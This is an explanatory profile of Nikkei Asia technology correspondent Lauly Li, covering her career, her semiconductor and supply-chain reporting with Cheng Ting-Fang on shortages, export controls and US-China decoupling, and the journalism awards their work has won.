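# Lauly Li, technology correspondent at Nikkei Asia

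## Who is Lauly Li, and when did she join Nikkei?

Lauly Li has been a technology correspondent for Nikkei Asia, the English-language business publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei, since March 2018. She works from Taipei and covers semiconductors, the technology rivalry between the United States and China, and the electronics supply chain. She co-writes many of her articles with Cheng Ting-Fang, the other Nikkei Asia technology correspondent in Taipei.

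Lauly Li has been a tech correspondent at Nikkei since March 2018, according to a short biographical note that several organisations have printed. Versions of the note appear in the National Press Foundation's *Lauly Li* and the Hinrich Foundation's *Lauly Li*. In 2022, Li shared a trade reporting prize that the National Press Foundation, a US body, runs and that is named after the Hinrich Foundation.

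The two notes probably come from one source, most likely a paragraph that Li or Nikkei supplied to both foundations. They make the same claims in the same order and in nearly the same words. Where they differ, the Hinrich version reads like a copy-edit of the other. It has "closely tracks how" instead of "tracks closely on how", and it writes "mega trend" as one word. If they do share a source, the second note adds no evidence for the date beyond the first.

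A third version of Li's biography has the same problem. On 8 December 2022 she spoke on a panel about chip supply chains, which the Asia Society, a US non-profit organisation, held with Nikkei Asia. Her biography is on the event page, Asia Society's *The Global Supply Chain and Semiconductor Industry*. Whoever rewrote it for the event kept the opening sentence about March 2018, but gave a different list of prizes and included a line on her experience.

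The note is still decent evidence for March 2018, since it came from Li or her employer and people generally know when they started a job. But it only dates her time as correspondent, so she could have joined Nikkei earlier in another role. Nothing in the three biographies suggests that she did.

According to the Asia Society, by late 2022 Li had covered the technology supply chain in Greater China, from chip manufacturing to final assembly, for more than eight years. She therefore started before the end of 2014, more than three years before March 2018. This is the only information about her earlier career in the three biographies. The Asia Society's doesn't include her employer for that period, and none of the three lists a school, a degree or a previous job.

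### Her job titles

Nikkei has described Li's job in more than one way. Michael Peel (2022), then Nikkei Asia's executive editor, called Li and Cheng staff writers based in Taiwan in *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize*. The Asia Society introduced her as tech correspondent the same year. Nikkei Asia (2025) used "tech correspondent Lauly Li" in a photo caption for its report on another award. It called her "Taipei tech correspondent" in January 2026 notes for its weekly podcast, *Tech Latest*, and used the same words for an episode that April.

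Li's change of label from "staff writer" to "correspondent" probably wasn't a promotion. The two labels overlap in 2022, and one person can be both, because "staff writer" separates employees from outside contributors while "tech correspondent" describes a beat. Nikkei also uses "staff writer" as a catch-all. The 2025 report that calls Li a tech correspondent in its caption has the byline "Nikkei staff writers". Cheng's labels match Li's in the same places, which also fits a house style better than two simultaneous promotions.

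### Nikkei Asia and the Financial Times

All three biographies say Li joined Nikkei Asia in March 2018, but the publication was then called *Nikkei Asian Review*. Nikkei had launched it under that name in 2013. *Nikkei to rename flagship English publication 'Nikkei Asia'* (Nikkei Asia, 2020) announced the new name, which took effect on 30 September 2020. The web address stayed the same. Li's articles from 2019 and 2021 therefore come from the same newsroom, even if citations give them different publishers.

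The stated reason for the change was that the old name no longer suited a digital publication. Editor-in-chief Shigesaburo Okumura told readers in *Welcome to Nikkei Asia* that the name should reflect a 24-hour news organisation. In the company's announcement, he said more bluntly that the staff had to free themselves from the word "Review". The publication had already begun to put online news first in 2017, the year before Li joined.

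Nikkei Asia said in a promotional announcement that in 2020 it had more than 100 reporters, editors and designers working in English, and could draw on about 1,400 Nikkei journalists around the world. Neither figure is surprising. A specialist beat at an English-language title of that size is a small operation, though reporters from the much larger Japanese newsroom sometimes contribute to English articles.

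Nikkei also owns the *Financial Times*, the London business daily, which it bought in 2015. Nikkei Asia credits FT editors and engineers with much of its digital overhaul. ASIFMA's *Nikkei (2020 C&L)*, a notice from an association of financial firms in Asia, describes the two titles as content partners that share selected articles and work on joint projects. They also supply the reporting for #techAsia, a newsletter on Asian technology. Li's work in Taipei can therefore reach FT readers who have never read Nikkei Asia.

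### How a phone gets made

The way an iPhone is made helps explain why a Japanese publisher would keep technology correspondents in Taipei. Apple designs the phone and its processor in California, but it has no factory that could make the processor. It sends the design to a contract manufacturer, a company that makes chips or assembles devices that others design and sell. The processor's manufacturer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, which Nikkei Asia described in October 2018 as the world's biggest contract chipmaker.

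TSMC builds the circuits up in layers on discs of silicon. The discs are then cut, packaged and tested, often by other companies, to make finished chips. The chips go to an assembly plant, as do the screen, memory, cameras, battery and several hundred smaller parts from suppliers across Asia and beyond. The assembler is also a contract manufacturer. The best known is Foxconn, another Taiwanese company. Its workers put the phone together, test it and pack it, and Apple sells it under its own name.

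Very little of this is visible to the buyer. *Taiwan's Tech Clout*, an old, undated lecture slide from the University of Pittsburgh, states that Taiwanese companies make thousands of items for the digital economy, that most are sold under another company's name, and that most are made in mainland China. Some production has since moved, and one of the 2026 podcast episodes with Li was about Google's plan to develop and make high-end phones in Vietnam. The slide is still a fair description of the industry when Li began covering it.

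The business is unusual in combining very large orders with very small margins. *Taiwan Remains at the Core of Apple’s Supply Chain* (2017), from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, weighs the usual advice that Taiwanese firms should build their own brands against what they earn by staying anonymous. Apple bargains hard on price, but in July 2017, shortly before a new iPhone, nine of its Taiwanese suppliers had revenue 9.7% higher than a year earlier. The thin margins mainly affect assemblers. A chipmaker that can do what few others can is in a much better position to set its price.

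American brands don't move the work elsewhere partly because of cost. In September 2018, with US tariffs on Chinese goods looming, Nikkei Asia reported a supplier's estimate that an iPhone made in the United States would cost $150 more. A supplier with plants in China has good reason to overstate the difference, but it is hard to dispute that making the phone in the US would cost more.

Suppliers also cluster. In the legal guide *Technology M and A 2026*, Chan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe Taiwan's semiconductor industry as a complete chain that starts with chip design. A company that needs a new part or a fix to an old one can often find the right engineers a short drive away, but a new factory in another country starts without those suppliers nearby.

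### Export controls and decoupling

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of listed technology to certain countries or companies. The case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, shaped Li's beat. The first Trump administration put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from American technology unless the supplier had a licence. Later rules also covered chips that foreign companies make with American equipment or software, which every advanced chipmaker uses to some extent. Washington could therefore stop a Taiwanese company from filling a Chinese company's order, although neither is American.

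Other Chinese companies feared they would be next after Huawei and bought more chips than they needed while they still could. The Asia Society's background note for the 2022 panel lists this hoarding among the causes of the worldwide chip shortage of those years. Peel describes an article by Cheng and Li that also traced the shortage to stockpiling before the pandemic. Nikkei Asia co-hosted the panel, so both accounts may well come from the same reporting. The explanation is plausible either way, because a busy factory will develop a backlog if enough buyers double their orders.

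Washington has kept adding to the rules. Its earlier controls mostly targeted named companies, but in 2022 it introduced broad controls on the Chinese chip sector. In June 2026 *Global supply chain*, a news page from the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, reported that the US Commerce Department had moved to keep Nvidia's AI chips from Chinese firms overseas. With each new rule, suppliers have to work out which customers they can still serve and with which products.

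These controls are part of decoupling, the separation of the US and Chinese technology industries so that neither depends on the other's products. Both governments have put money into it. China set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014, known in the industry as the Big Fund. The United States approved its $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, two years after it persuaded TSMC to build an advanced plant in Arizona. Japan also attracted a TSMC plant.

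Chipmaking takes hundreds of machines, materials, chemicals and gases from companies on several continents, and the Asia Society note concludes that no single country can do it all. This is an argument against complete decoupling in which one country supplies itself. It is a weaker argument against a split into two rival blocs, each with enough members to supply most of these inputs, and weaker still against separation in one product at a time. For example, a phone maker can replace an American chip with a Chinese one and still buy its memory from South Korea. Much of the reporting on decoupling is about which of these smaller separations have actually happened.

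### Why Taipei

Taiwanese contract manufacturers get their orders from American brands and have many of their factories in China, but the managers who accept the orders and decide where to build are mostly in Taiwan. If a brand wants to move some laptop production out of China, its assembler has to know early so that it can find land, hire workers and ask the parts makers to follow. Dozens of companies around Taipei may hear about the move before the brand announces anything. They have good reason to keep quiet, since a supplier that talks can lose the customer, but a reporter who lives nearby can ask more than one of them.

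Some of the evidence is public. Companies on the Taiwanese stock exchange publish their revenue every month, while American companies usually report every quarter, so a weak month at an assembler can be an early sign that a phone is selling badly. The nine suppliers in the AmCham Taiwan article came from a watchlist that *Nikkei Asian Review* kept for this purpose in 2017, so the publication was already using Taiwanese suppliers to track Apple before Li joined.

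The tariff fight between the United States and China broke out within months of March 2018. That June, Nikkei Asia ran a headline about American technology companies returning to Taiwan as ties with China soured, with Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples. By October, it was reporting that TSMC had cut its growth target again because of trade worries. These headlines carry no bylines, so they don't show what Li herself wrote, but they give an idea of how quickly a beat about components became one about geopolitics.

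Being in Taiwan also gives a reporter access to business and political leaders, at least in some weeks of the year. In 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Taipei for meetings before Computex, a large technology trade show held there. President Lai Ching-te opened the show on 2 June by arguing that the status quo with China was the best protection for supply chains (Hallam, 2026, *Taiwan's Lai*). Two days later TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, met the press after the company's shareholders' meeting.

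Wei took questions there about South Korea's plan for a chip cluster and Arizona's attempt to build its own supply chain. Chen (2026), in *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*, gives his answer in the headline, and it is the view TSMC's chairman would be expected to hold. In July, Chen was less sure. *Nvidia remaps Asia's AI supply chain, raising fresh questions over Taiwan's edge* (Chen, 2026) described generative AI as changing how countries divide up design, manufacturing and infrastructure. If more of that work leaves Taiwan, some of the decisions may still be made there, because the companies building plants abroad are often Taiwanese, as with TSMC's factory in Arizona.

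## What does she report on?

Li mostly reports on where electronics parts come from and what companies do when a war, a trade rule or a rush of orders cuts off the supply. She wrote nearly all of her best-known articles with Cheng. The earliest cover shortages at Apple and in chipmaking, and later ones follow Chinese companies as they replace foreign parts. Her 2026 work also covers AI hardware.

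### Shortages in 2021 and 2022

In autumn 2021, Apple couldn't make enough of its new iPhone 13. Cheng and Li looked for the reason in the phone's components and interviewed more than 20 executives on three continents. Their article, *Apple's nightmare before Christmas* (2021), was the lead story in Nikkei Asia's 9 December issue.

Assemblers are normally busiest in early October. In 2021, Foxconn, Pegatron and other suppliers instead cut production for several days and gave workers time off rather than overtime, for the first time in more than a decade, according to MacRumors' *Nikkei Does Deep Dive Into Apple's 'Nightmare Before Christmas' Supply Chain Issues* (2021). Apple moved parts from iPads and older iPhones to the iPhone 13, but iPhone 13 output was still 20% below plan, and iPad output was 50% below.

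The missing parts were mostly cheap ones. ChannelNews' *Apple Facing Worst Nightmare, Retailers Stock Issues* repeats the article's breakdown of the iPhone 13 Pro Max, which has more than 2,000 components. Apple was short of power management chips from Texas Instruments, transceivers from Nexperia and connectivity chips from Broadcom, rather than expensive parts such as the $45 processor or the display, which could cost up to $105. Display Daily's *Apple's 'Nightmare Before Christmas' in the Supply Chain* adds that such cheap parts used to cost a few cents and that other products use them too. Apple therefore had to compete for them with the makers of other devices, and it can't sell a phone that is missing even one part.

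The size of the shortfall depends on the period and the models counted. By early December, Apple was on course to make 83 to 85 million iPhone 13s by the end of the year instead of 100 million. That is 15% to 17% short, so the 20% figure probably covers only the autumn. For all iPhones over the whole year, Display Daily gives a shortfall of 15 million from a plan of 230 million, or about 6.5%. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, put the cost of supply constraints around the launch at more than $6 billion.

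Cheng and Li blamed Apple's supply chain problems on lockdowns in Vietnam and Malaysia, power restrictions in China and soaring demand for chips. AppleInsider's *New report sheds light on Apple's supply chain issues, highlights pre-pandemic problems* noted that they also traced the problems back to the trade conflict between the United States and China. They also blamed the Chinese stockpiling of chips that came with that conflict.

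Li had covered the stockpiling while it was going on. In *Huawei stockpiled 12 months of parts ahead of US ban*, published on 17 May 2019, Cheng, Li and Liu (2019) reported that Huawei had told suppliers six months earlier, around November 2018, that it wanted a year's worth of crucial components. This is better evidence than what executives remembered in 2021, because in 2019 the shortage hadn't happened yet and nobody was looking for its causes. It doesn't show how much of the shortage the stockpiling caused. A company with a large stockpile can buy less the next year, so Huawei's purchases only help explain the 2021 shortage if it kept buying or if other companies did the same.

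Cheng and Li's sources also disagreed with Bloomberg's about demand. Bloomberg had reported that Apple was telling suppliers of slowing interest in the phone. Cheng and Li heard that Apple wanted suppliers to speed up again from November to January, and one component supplier said Apple had assured it that orders were postponed, not lost. Apple needed its suppliers to keep capacity free, so this source could have reported the conversation accurately and still been wrong about demand.

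The reporters had much less time to cover the next shortage. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and less than 36 hours later Nikkei Asia published a report by Cheng, Li and their colleague Kim Jaewon on the threat to industrial gas supplies. Chipmakers use one of these gases, neon, in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to the National Press Foundation's summary of the article, Ukraine controlled 70% of the world's neon supply. Kim reported from Seoul on the South Korean companies that would be affected.

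The 70% figure is at the top of the usual range. *Noble gases and the shock of war*, from the professional optics society SPIE, puts Ukraine's share of production before the invasion at 50% to 70%. Even a 50% share would worry a chipmaker without another supplier, but the biggest chipmakers had another. *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites statements by Samsung, SK Hynix, Renesas and Rohm that they had enough neon from China.

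They probably paid a lot for it. The Chinese price rose from 400 yuan per cubic metre in October 2021 to 1,600 in February 2022, and much of that rise must have come before the invasion, which began in the last days of February. A year into the war, SPIE described a significant effect on costs. The article was right about the industry's exposure, but higher prices seem to have hurt large chipmakers more than lost output did.

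### "The Resilience Myth"

By the summer of 2022 governments had promised more than $100 billion in subsidies for local chip production. Cheng and Li spent five months interviewing more than two dozen senior executives in the United States, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan, and concluded in Nikkei Asia's *The resilience myth* (2022) that the policy rested on a mistake. Their argument goes roughly like this:

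1. A chip factory needs hundreds of machines, parts, chemicals and gases, and the companies that supply them have suppliers of their own.
2. For many of these items only a few companies can meet the standard, and they are often in one country.
3. A new supplier needs years to reach that standard, even with plenty of money.
4. A country that pays for chip factories at home will therefore still import much of what goes into them.
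5. No country can have a complete chip supply chain of its own, and decoupling the Western and Chinese industries is impossible for now.

The evidence for the first two steps is very good, and much of it concerns plastic parts for chipmaking machines. In June 2022 TSMC sent a team to Japan to find out why its machines were late, Nikkei Asia reported. Screen, which makes cleaning machines for chip plants, said it couldn't get enough valves, tubes, pumps and containers. These parts carry corrosive chemicals and very pure water, so their makers use plastics called fluoropolymers. Only Chemours of the United States and Daikin of Japan supply one of them, PFA. Fluoropolymers are made from the mineral fluorspar, and China produces nearly 60% of the world's supply. A shortage of American plastic or Chinese fluorspar may therefore delay a Japanese machine ordered by a Taiwanese chipmaker.

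The Boston Consulting Group counted at least 50 chokepoints where one country or region supplies 65% or more of an item.

For the third step, the article gives executives' estimates. Rotarex of Luxembourg has close to 80% of the market for the valves on chipmakers' gas cylinders, and some executives thought a newcomer would need 10 to 20 years to pass every government's tests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. It gets their mirrors from Zeiss of Germany, and a second mirror supplier would need five to ten years of joint work to produce even initial results.

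China is the main example of money not being enough. Beijing was directing 1.5 trillion yuan ($221 billion) of public and private investment into chips, but local production had risen only from 12.7% to 16.7% of China's needs in ten years. This comparison is a bit unfair because the 1.5 trillion appears to combine about 500 billion that the first state chip fund had already attracted with 1 trillion still expected from the second, which couldn't have increased production yet.

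Cheng and Li also warned that if every region builds its own factories, the world will have too many and some may stand idle. But Bertrand Loy, chief executive of the American supplier Entegris, thought the industry could support some regional manufacturing, though not everywhere, once its revenue reached $1 trillion, which forecasters expected by 2030. The worry about idle plants looks premature, because in 2026 Li was reporting shortages of nearly every kind of chip.

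The bigger problem is that the title is about resilience, but the evidence is about self-sufficiency. A country can become more resilient without making everything itself, for example by holding larger stocks or finding a second supplier in a friendly country. In the article, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, accepts that not even a continent could be self-sufficient, and Janet Yellen, the US Treasury secretary, proposes "friendshoring", or relying on trusted countries. Cheng and Li reply that friendly countries can fall out. In 2019, for example, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of photoresists, which are essential for making chips.

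That is a fair reply, but friendshoring still makes the fifth step much weaker for the West than for China. Nearly all the hard-to-replace companies in the article are American, European or Japanese, so a Western bloc would start with ASML, Zeiss, Rotarex, Chemours and Daikin. It would mainly worry about raw materials such as fluorspar, which Mexico and others also mine. China already has fluorspar but would have to replace those companies.

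The article also illustrates how Li uses industry sources. Executives from Merck, BASF and Entegris made general statements on the record about materials and costs. Anonymous sources described TSMC's meetings in Japan and a box that arrived with 10 of the 100 parts ordered. Their anonymity is understandable, but it makes the news harder for readers to check than the background. Sometimes a company confirms part of the story. Unnamed sources said that customers were waiting two years for some ASML machines, and ASML's spokesperson acknowledged some delays.

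### Chinese substitutes

In 2024 Cheng and Li looked at decoupling from the Chinese side in the series "China's tech industry fights back". Nikkei Asia lists three articles in it, on undersea cables, Huawei's suppliers and phone screens. Cheng and Li found that Chinese companies were replacing foreign technology far more successfully than a reader of the 2022 article might have expected.

The first, Nikkei Asia's *China's subsea cable drive defies U.S. sanctions*, came out that June. Undersea cables carry more than 95% of the world's data, and companies from the United States, Europe and Japan had dominated the business for decades. An executive at FiberHome, a cable maker in Wuhan that Washington blacklisted in 2020, told the reporters that China could make every component itself, and outside experts agreed. The reporters also analyzed company and government documents and found that China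 had financed, built or upgraded at least 65 international projects in about ten years.

Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said cables were easier for China than chips because the technology is well established and doesn't advance greatly every year. But China owned fewer than 10 of the world's 60 cable-laying ships, and a consultant thought FiberHome would need significant time to become competitive, since nobody wants to lift a faulty cable from thousands of metres down.

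Politics now limits the undersea cable business more than engineering does. The backers of one cable between Hong Kong and California had laid 85% of it when the project stalled, because Washington didn't want a cable with Chinese investors to land on US territory and Beijing could block permits near Hong Kong. Analysts expected two networks to emerge, one led by the United States and the other by China. This is about as close to real decoupling as anything in Li's reporting, but data can still travel between the two through third countries.

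US export controls had largely not targeted phone screens. Nikkei Asia's *China's foldable phones herald conquest of OLED screen market* reports that Samsung Display and LG Display of South Korea had less than 60% of the smartphone market for OLED displays, which are thinner and more flexible than older screens, in 2024, down from nearly 90% five years earlier. Chinese makers had more than 40%. They charged $30 to $40 a screen, compared with Samsung's $80 to $100, and usually added some free screens to make up for defects.

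An executive at Merck told the reporters that display production, unlike chipmaking, breaks down into standard stages that a company can improve one at a time. Subsidies also mattered. Everdisplay, one of the Chinese suppliers, hadn't made a profit since it began reporting earnings in 2018. The industry executives thought tension with Washington had sped up China's progress, though sanctions can't fully explain it, since China had already overtaken its rivals in older LCD screens. One executive said Huawei was putting better screens and cameras in its phones because it couldn't buy the best chips.

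*Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* (Nikkei Asia, December 2024) deals most directly with the chips themselves. Huawei had sent teams of engineers to little-known Chinese suppliers to improve their technology. One team went to SJ Semiconductor to work on packaging, which joins several chips into one unit and is very important for AI processors. SJ could now offer an alternative to TSMC's packaging, at about a tenth of TSMC's peak capacity. Another supplier, SiEn, was testing production of 14-nanometre chips, while TSMC was already making more advanced 3-nanometre ones.

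Most of this comes from unnamed executives, and Huawei and the three suppliers in the article didn't respond to requests for comment. Washington added SiEn and another of the suppliers, SwaySure, to its blacklist that same month, which gives the account some outside support. Overall, the reporters found that export controls had kept China from making the most advanced chips but had sped up its replacement of foreign suppliers in circuit boards, batteries, camera lenses, displays and some simpler chips. Huawei's consumer chairman, Richard Yu, said the company could source every part of its latest phone in China. Martijn Rasser of the research company Datenna thought Huawei was "clearly struggling", because too few of its advanced chips were usable for production to be economical.

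Early in 2025, Cheng and Li reported on a way around the controls that still depended on foreign technology. Nikkei Asia (2026) credits them with the article, *China's state-backed labs provide a lifeline for US-blacklisted chip suppliers*. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) has been on the US blacklist since 2022. Before mass production, YMTC engineers tested new designs at a separate laboratory in Wuhan, which could get foreign equipment and services more easily. Other laboratories compared Chinese machines with the leading foreign ones, which helps Chinese toolmakers see what they still have to fix.

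Chinese universities and institutes may be finding it harder to buy foreign equipment. An executive at a European supplier of measuring equipment said the company might need an export licence for almost everything it sold to them. China also has other places to test its own tools. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes JHICC, a blacklisted former memory chipmaker, as a key base for trying out domestic equipment and materials.

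The later reporting narrows the claim in "The Resilience Myth" without refuting it. The 2022 claim was about the whole chip supply chain, and in 2024 and 2025 China still lacked the best chips and the best machines for making them. But it had replaced foreign screens, lenses, batteries and cables, one product at a time, so "impossible for now" did not mean that foreign suppliers of ordinary components were safe.

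### Patents and AI hardware in 2026

The two industries were still doing business with each other in the autumn of 2026. Li's #techAsia issue *No DRAM but plenty of good drama in Asia* (2026) summarises a report that she and Cheng wrote that week about Huawei and Qualcomm, the American chip designer. The companies had agreed to license patents in 5G, AI and networking to each other, and Qualcomm would also buy some of Huawei's US patents. This would be the first time in their 25 years of dealings that Qualcomm paid Huawei more for intellectual property than it received.

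Li didn't give a price, but she reported that the deal was worth more than $133.9 million, the threshold for a regulatory review in Washington. The patents cover design principles that Huawei developed to get around US export controls, so an American company would be paying for something that American policy helped to bring about. The deal transfers patents, not chips, and doesn't give Huawei access to the factories it lost. The same issue summarises reporting by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the Financial Times on Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with 89 data centres built or planned. They ask whether Chinese factories can make enough advanced processors to fill the data centres.

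Li also wrote that, amid the AI build-out, the industry was short of almost every kind of part, including DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers. Prices were already rising early in the year. Nikkei Asia's *Chip price hikes spread as Asia's chipmakers plan record spending* reported that the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond expected its average price to rise by more than 30% in the first quarter, and that its president had visited equipment suppliers to ask for faster deliveries.

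Li's own evidence in the newsletter comes from two conversations. A source at a Japanese component maker had been busy since the summer taking Taiwanese clients to Japan, where they wanted to persuade his company's managers to sell them more. An executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers texted her during the Mid-Autumn Festival holiday that he and his colleagues were in the factory trying to keep up with orders, tired but very happy.

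She had meant to ask both of them whether the supply chain was worried about talk of a slowdown in frontier AI development, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had raised. She wrote that what they told her about their work had already answered the question. She linked to a Nikkei Asia article, "Tech supply chain shrugs off AI slowdown calls as demand booms", without saying who wrote it.

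The remark was about orders, and neither Li nor the two sources took a position on whether AI development should slow down. The sources' accounts are also quite limited evidence about future demand, because factories in early October were working on orders already placed, and a slowdown at the AI companies might take months to reach a parts maker. The trips to Japan could even be a warning sign if the clients were ordering more than they needed, as Chinese companies did before 2021.

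Other people in the industry said the same thing, though. In September, *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) reported that chip industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower frontier development. These sources also make their living from that demand, but they would be among the first to notice if customers started cancelling orders.

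## How does she work with Cheng Ting-Fang, and how has their work been judged?

Cheng Ting-Fang has shared every major prize Li's reporting has won. The two work in the same city on nearly the same beat, and they share bylines on quick scoops, long features and series that run for months.

There is little sign that Li and Cheng divide their work by subject. The National Press Foundation describes Cheng's beat as hardware, chip supply chains and the effect of US-China tension on chips. Its profile of Li also covers chips and the US-China rivalry, and adds the assembly of finished products. Their joint articles cover both chips and assembly. Neither profile mentions who finds the sources or writes the drafts.

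Colleagues in other cities join them when a story needs local reporting. Kim Jaewon reported from Seoul for the 2022 article on chipmaking gases. Cheng and Li worked with Coco Liu in Hong Kong and Shunsuke Tabeta in Chongqing on a set of 2019 scoops about electronics makers that wanted to leave China, as Grace Li (2020), another Nikkei staff writer, reported in *Nikkei Asian Review wins 4 top prizes at SOPA awards*. Tabeta, this time in Beijing, and Tsubasa Suruga, in Singapore, contributed to the 2024 article on undersea cables, according to Nikkei Asia.

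Sometimes reporters contribute to the same package but not the same article. "Decoupling: The U.S.-China Relationship Unraveled" combined several pieces. Cheng and Li wrote about Huawei's secret plan to beat the American clampdown, Coco Liu and Yifan Yu wrote about Chinese students and American universities, and the columnist Yasu Ota wrote about the wider technology war. A joint prize for such a package is weaker evidence than a joint byline that people reported together.

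Cheng's name usually comes before Li's, including in most of Nikkei's announcements and in the winners' list from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA, 2025), which gives annual journalism awards in Hong Kong. The exception is a feature that won a gold medal in 2021, for which Nikkei Asia (2021) lists Li first.

The usual order of their names is alphabetical, so it may mean nothing. It could also reflect rank, since Cheng's foundation profile has the title "chief tech correspondent", although Nikkei used "tech correspondent" for both of them in 2025. Neither explanation fits the 2021 feature, which names Li first. Li may have led that one, or the two may take turns, as reporters who often write together sometimes do. Nikkei's announcement gives no reason for the order and doesn't show who did what.

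They also work separately. Cheng, but not Li, was one of ten reporters on "Women's wealth in Asia", which won a 2023 SOPA award for reporting on women's issues. Li has written the #techAsia newsletter under her own name.

### The prizes

Besides SOPA, two organisations have each given the pair's work more than one award: the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA), which runs the Asian Media Awards, and the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), a US body that runs the Best in Business Awards.

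| Awarded | Prize | Honoured work | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SOPA, scoop | "China business connections buckle under U.S. pressure" | Cheng and Li |
| 2020 | SOPA, explanatory reporting | "Decoupling: The U.S.-China Relationship Unraveled" | Yasu Ota, Cheng, Li, Yifan Yu and Coco Liu |
| 2021 | WAN-IFRA, gold for feature writing | "Inside the US campaign to cut China out of the tech supply chain" | Li and Cheng |
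| 2022 | SABEW, general excellence for 2021 | A portfolio that included the pair's iPhone article | Nikkei Asia as a whole |
| 2022 | WAN-IFRA, silver for features | An article on Beijing's secret chipmaking champions | Cheng and Li |
| 2022, presented in February 2023 | Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade | Supply chain coverage, including the gas article and "The Resilience Myth" | Cheng and Li |
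| 2025 | SOPA, technology reporting | "China's tech industry fights back" | Cheng and Li |
| 2026 | SABEW, economics for 2025 | "Chinese companies find ways around U.S. trade barriers" | Stella Yifan Xie, Pak Yiu, Cheng, Li and Wataru Suzuki |

Five of the eight prizes went to Cheng and Li alone, but some of these were for work that included other people's reporting. SOPA (2020) lists only the two of them for the scoop award, omitting Coco Liu and Tabeta, and its 2025 list likewise omits Suruga and Tabeta. These omissions aren't necessarily unfair, since a colleague may have supplied only a few paragraphs.

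Of the awards, Li has the least claim to the one for general excellence. According to Talking Biz News, a news site about business journalism, winners in that category submitted work from at least three of five areas of coverage. Nikkei Asia (2022) lists the other work in its portfolio as a report led by Lien Hoang on Vietnamese workers who slept in their factories during the pandemic and one led by Dominic Faulder on Asia's dependence on coal. But the judges singled out the iPhone article, so it probably helped. Cheng's profile fairly describes her as a member of a winning team.

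The economics award honoured three articles. Cheng and Li wrote about the state-backed laboratories that help blacklisted chip companies, Xie and Yiu about how Chinese logistics companies challenge US tariff enforcement, and Suzuki about China's push to sell more around the world. Nikkei Asia quotes the judges praising the team for unpacking "complex patterns of tariff evasion". This describes Xie and Yiu's article much better than Cheng and Li's, in which the chip companies faced export controls.

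### How strong was the competition?

The 2025 SOPA award looks like the hardest of the pair's SOPA prizes to win. In 2020 *Nikkei Asian Review* competed in SOPA's regional group, while *The Wall Street Journal* won the global scoop award. Nikkei also received the regional group's honorable mention for scoops, for an interview with the former Nissan boss Carlos Ghosn in a detention house. By 2025 Nikkei Asia was in the global group, where a *Wall Street Journal* series on China's attempt to "delete" American technology received the honorable mention. The two entries covered nearly the same subject, so the judges could compare them directly.

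WAN-IFRA's 2021 awards drew 34 media companies from nine countries. SABEW's contests are bigger, with 1,277 submissions from 194 news organisations for 2021, according to its *2021 Best in Business Awards Honorees* (2022), and 988 from 150 for 2025. But SABEW splits most categories by staff size, and Nikkei Asia won the economics award in the medium division, for organisations with 51 to 150 people. SABEW's *2025 Best in Business Awards* (2026) lists *The Boston Globe* and Bloomberg News in the large division, so Nikkei Asia didn't have to beat them. Still, the medium division isn't weak, and its 2021 honorees included *The Atlantic*, ProPublica and *Wired*.

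The Hinrich award went to a *Washington Post* team in 2020 and a *Wall Street Journal* team in 2021. The year Cheng and Li won, the National Press Foundation gave the honorable mention to Gbenga Salau of Nigeria's *Guardian*, who spent three months reporting on herbal products with false labels.

### What the judges liked

Award judges have repeatedly praised the pair's detailed reporting on components. In its 2020 comments on the decoupling package, SOPA singled out the look inside a Huawei phone to find where the key parts came from. SABEW's judges liked the iPhone article for a similar reason, saying it exposed Apple's problems by going through the phone's components. This is probably the pair's most distinctive method. It makes "decoupling" concrete by identifying a part, the company that makes it and the country that could cut off its supply.

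The three Hinrich judges, Richard Dunham, Elaine Kurtenbach and Derek Wallbank, thought it was difficult to explain an idea as hazy as decoupling in terms of actual trading relations, precisely enough for business readers. They called the work "fascinating".

SOPA's scoop judges cared more about speed, calling the 2019 stories "way ahead of the competition" and crediting them with identifying a major trend. Grace Li says more specifically that Cheng and Lauly Li were the first to identify several global electronics makers, including Apple and Microsoft, that wanted to move substantial production out of China. Nikkei has an interest in saying so, but publication dates are public, so a rival could easily expose the claim if it were false.

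Judges also repeatedly praised the graphics. SOPA's judges did so in 2020 and 2025, the Hinrich judges thought the infographics added significant value, and SABEW's judges called the graphics in the general excellence portfolio "memorable". The SOPA credits for Cheng and Li's work list no designers, although The Reporter, a Chinese-language publication, named designers and editors in several of its 2020 entries. Some of the praise for the pair's clear explanations therefore belongs to people who weren't credited.

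The most generous comment on Cheng and Li's work came from the jury of the 2023 Osborn Elliott Prize, which gave the $10,000 award to Sue-Lin Wong and David Rennie of *The Economist* for their China coverage. In Asia Society's *Sue-Lin Wong and David Rennie of The Economist Win Osborn Elliott Journalism Prize* (2023), the jury also praised three other entries, including Cheng and Li's semiconductor package, which it called "extraordinarily detailed". It described the pair as "two of the world's most knowledgeable tech reporters".

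That is high praise from a jury with former top editors of *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Los Angeles Times*. But the jury also wrote that the package "demonstrated the futility" of trying to shorten and nationalise chip supply chains. This goes too far, because the evidence in "The Resilience Myth" doesn't rule out friendshoring. The editors' experience qualifies them to judge reporting, but not necessarily claims about industrial policy.

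A jury can judge whether an article is clear, detailed and early, but it also usually can't check a figure with an unnamed executive. A prize is some evidence that experienced journalists found the account credible, but it doesn't confirm that every company in the article did what the sources expected.

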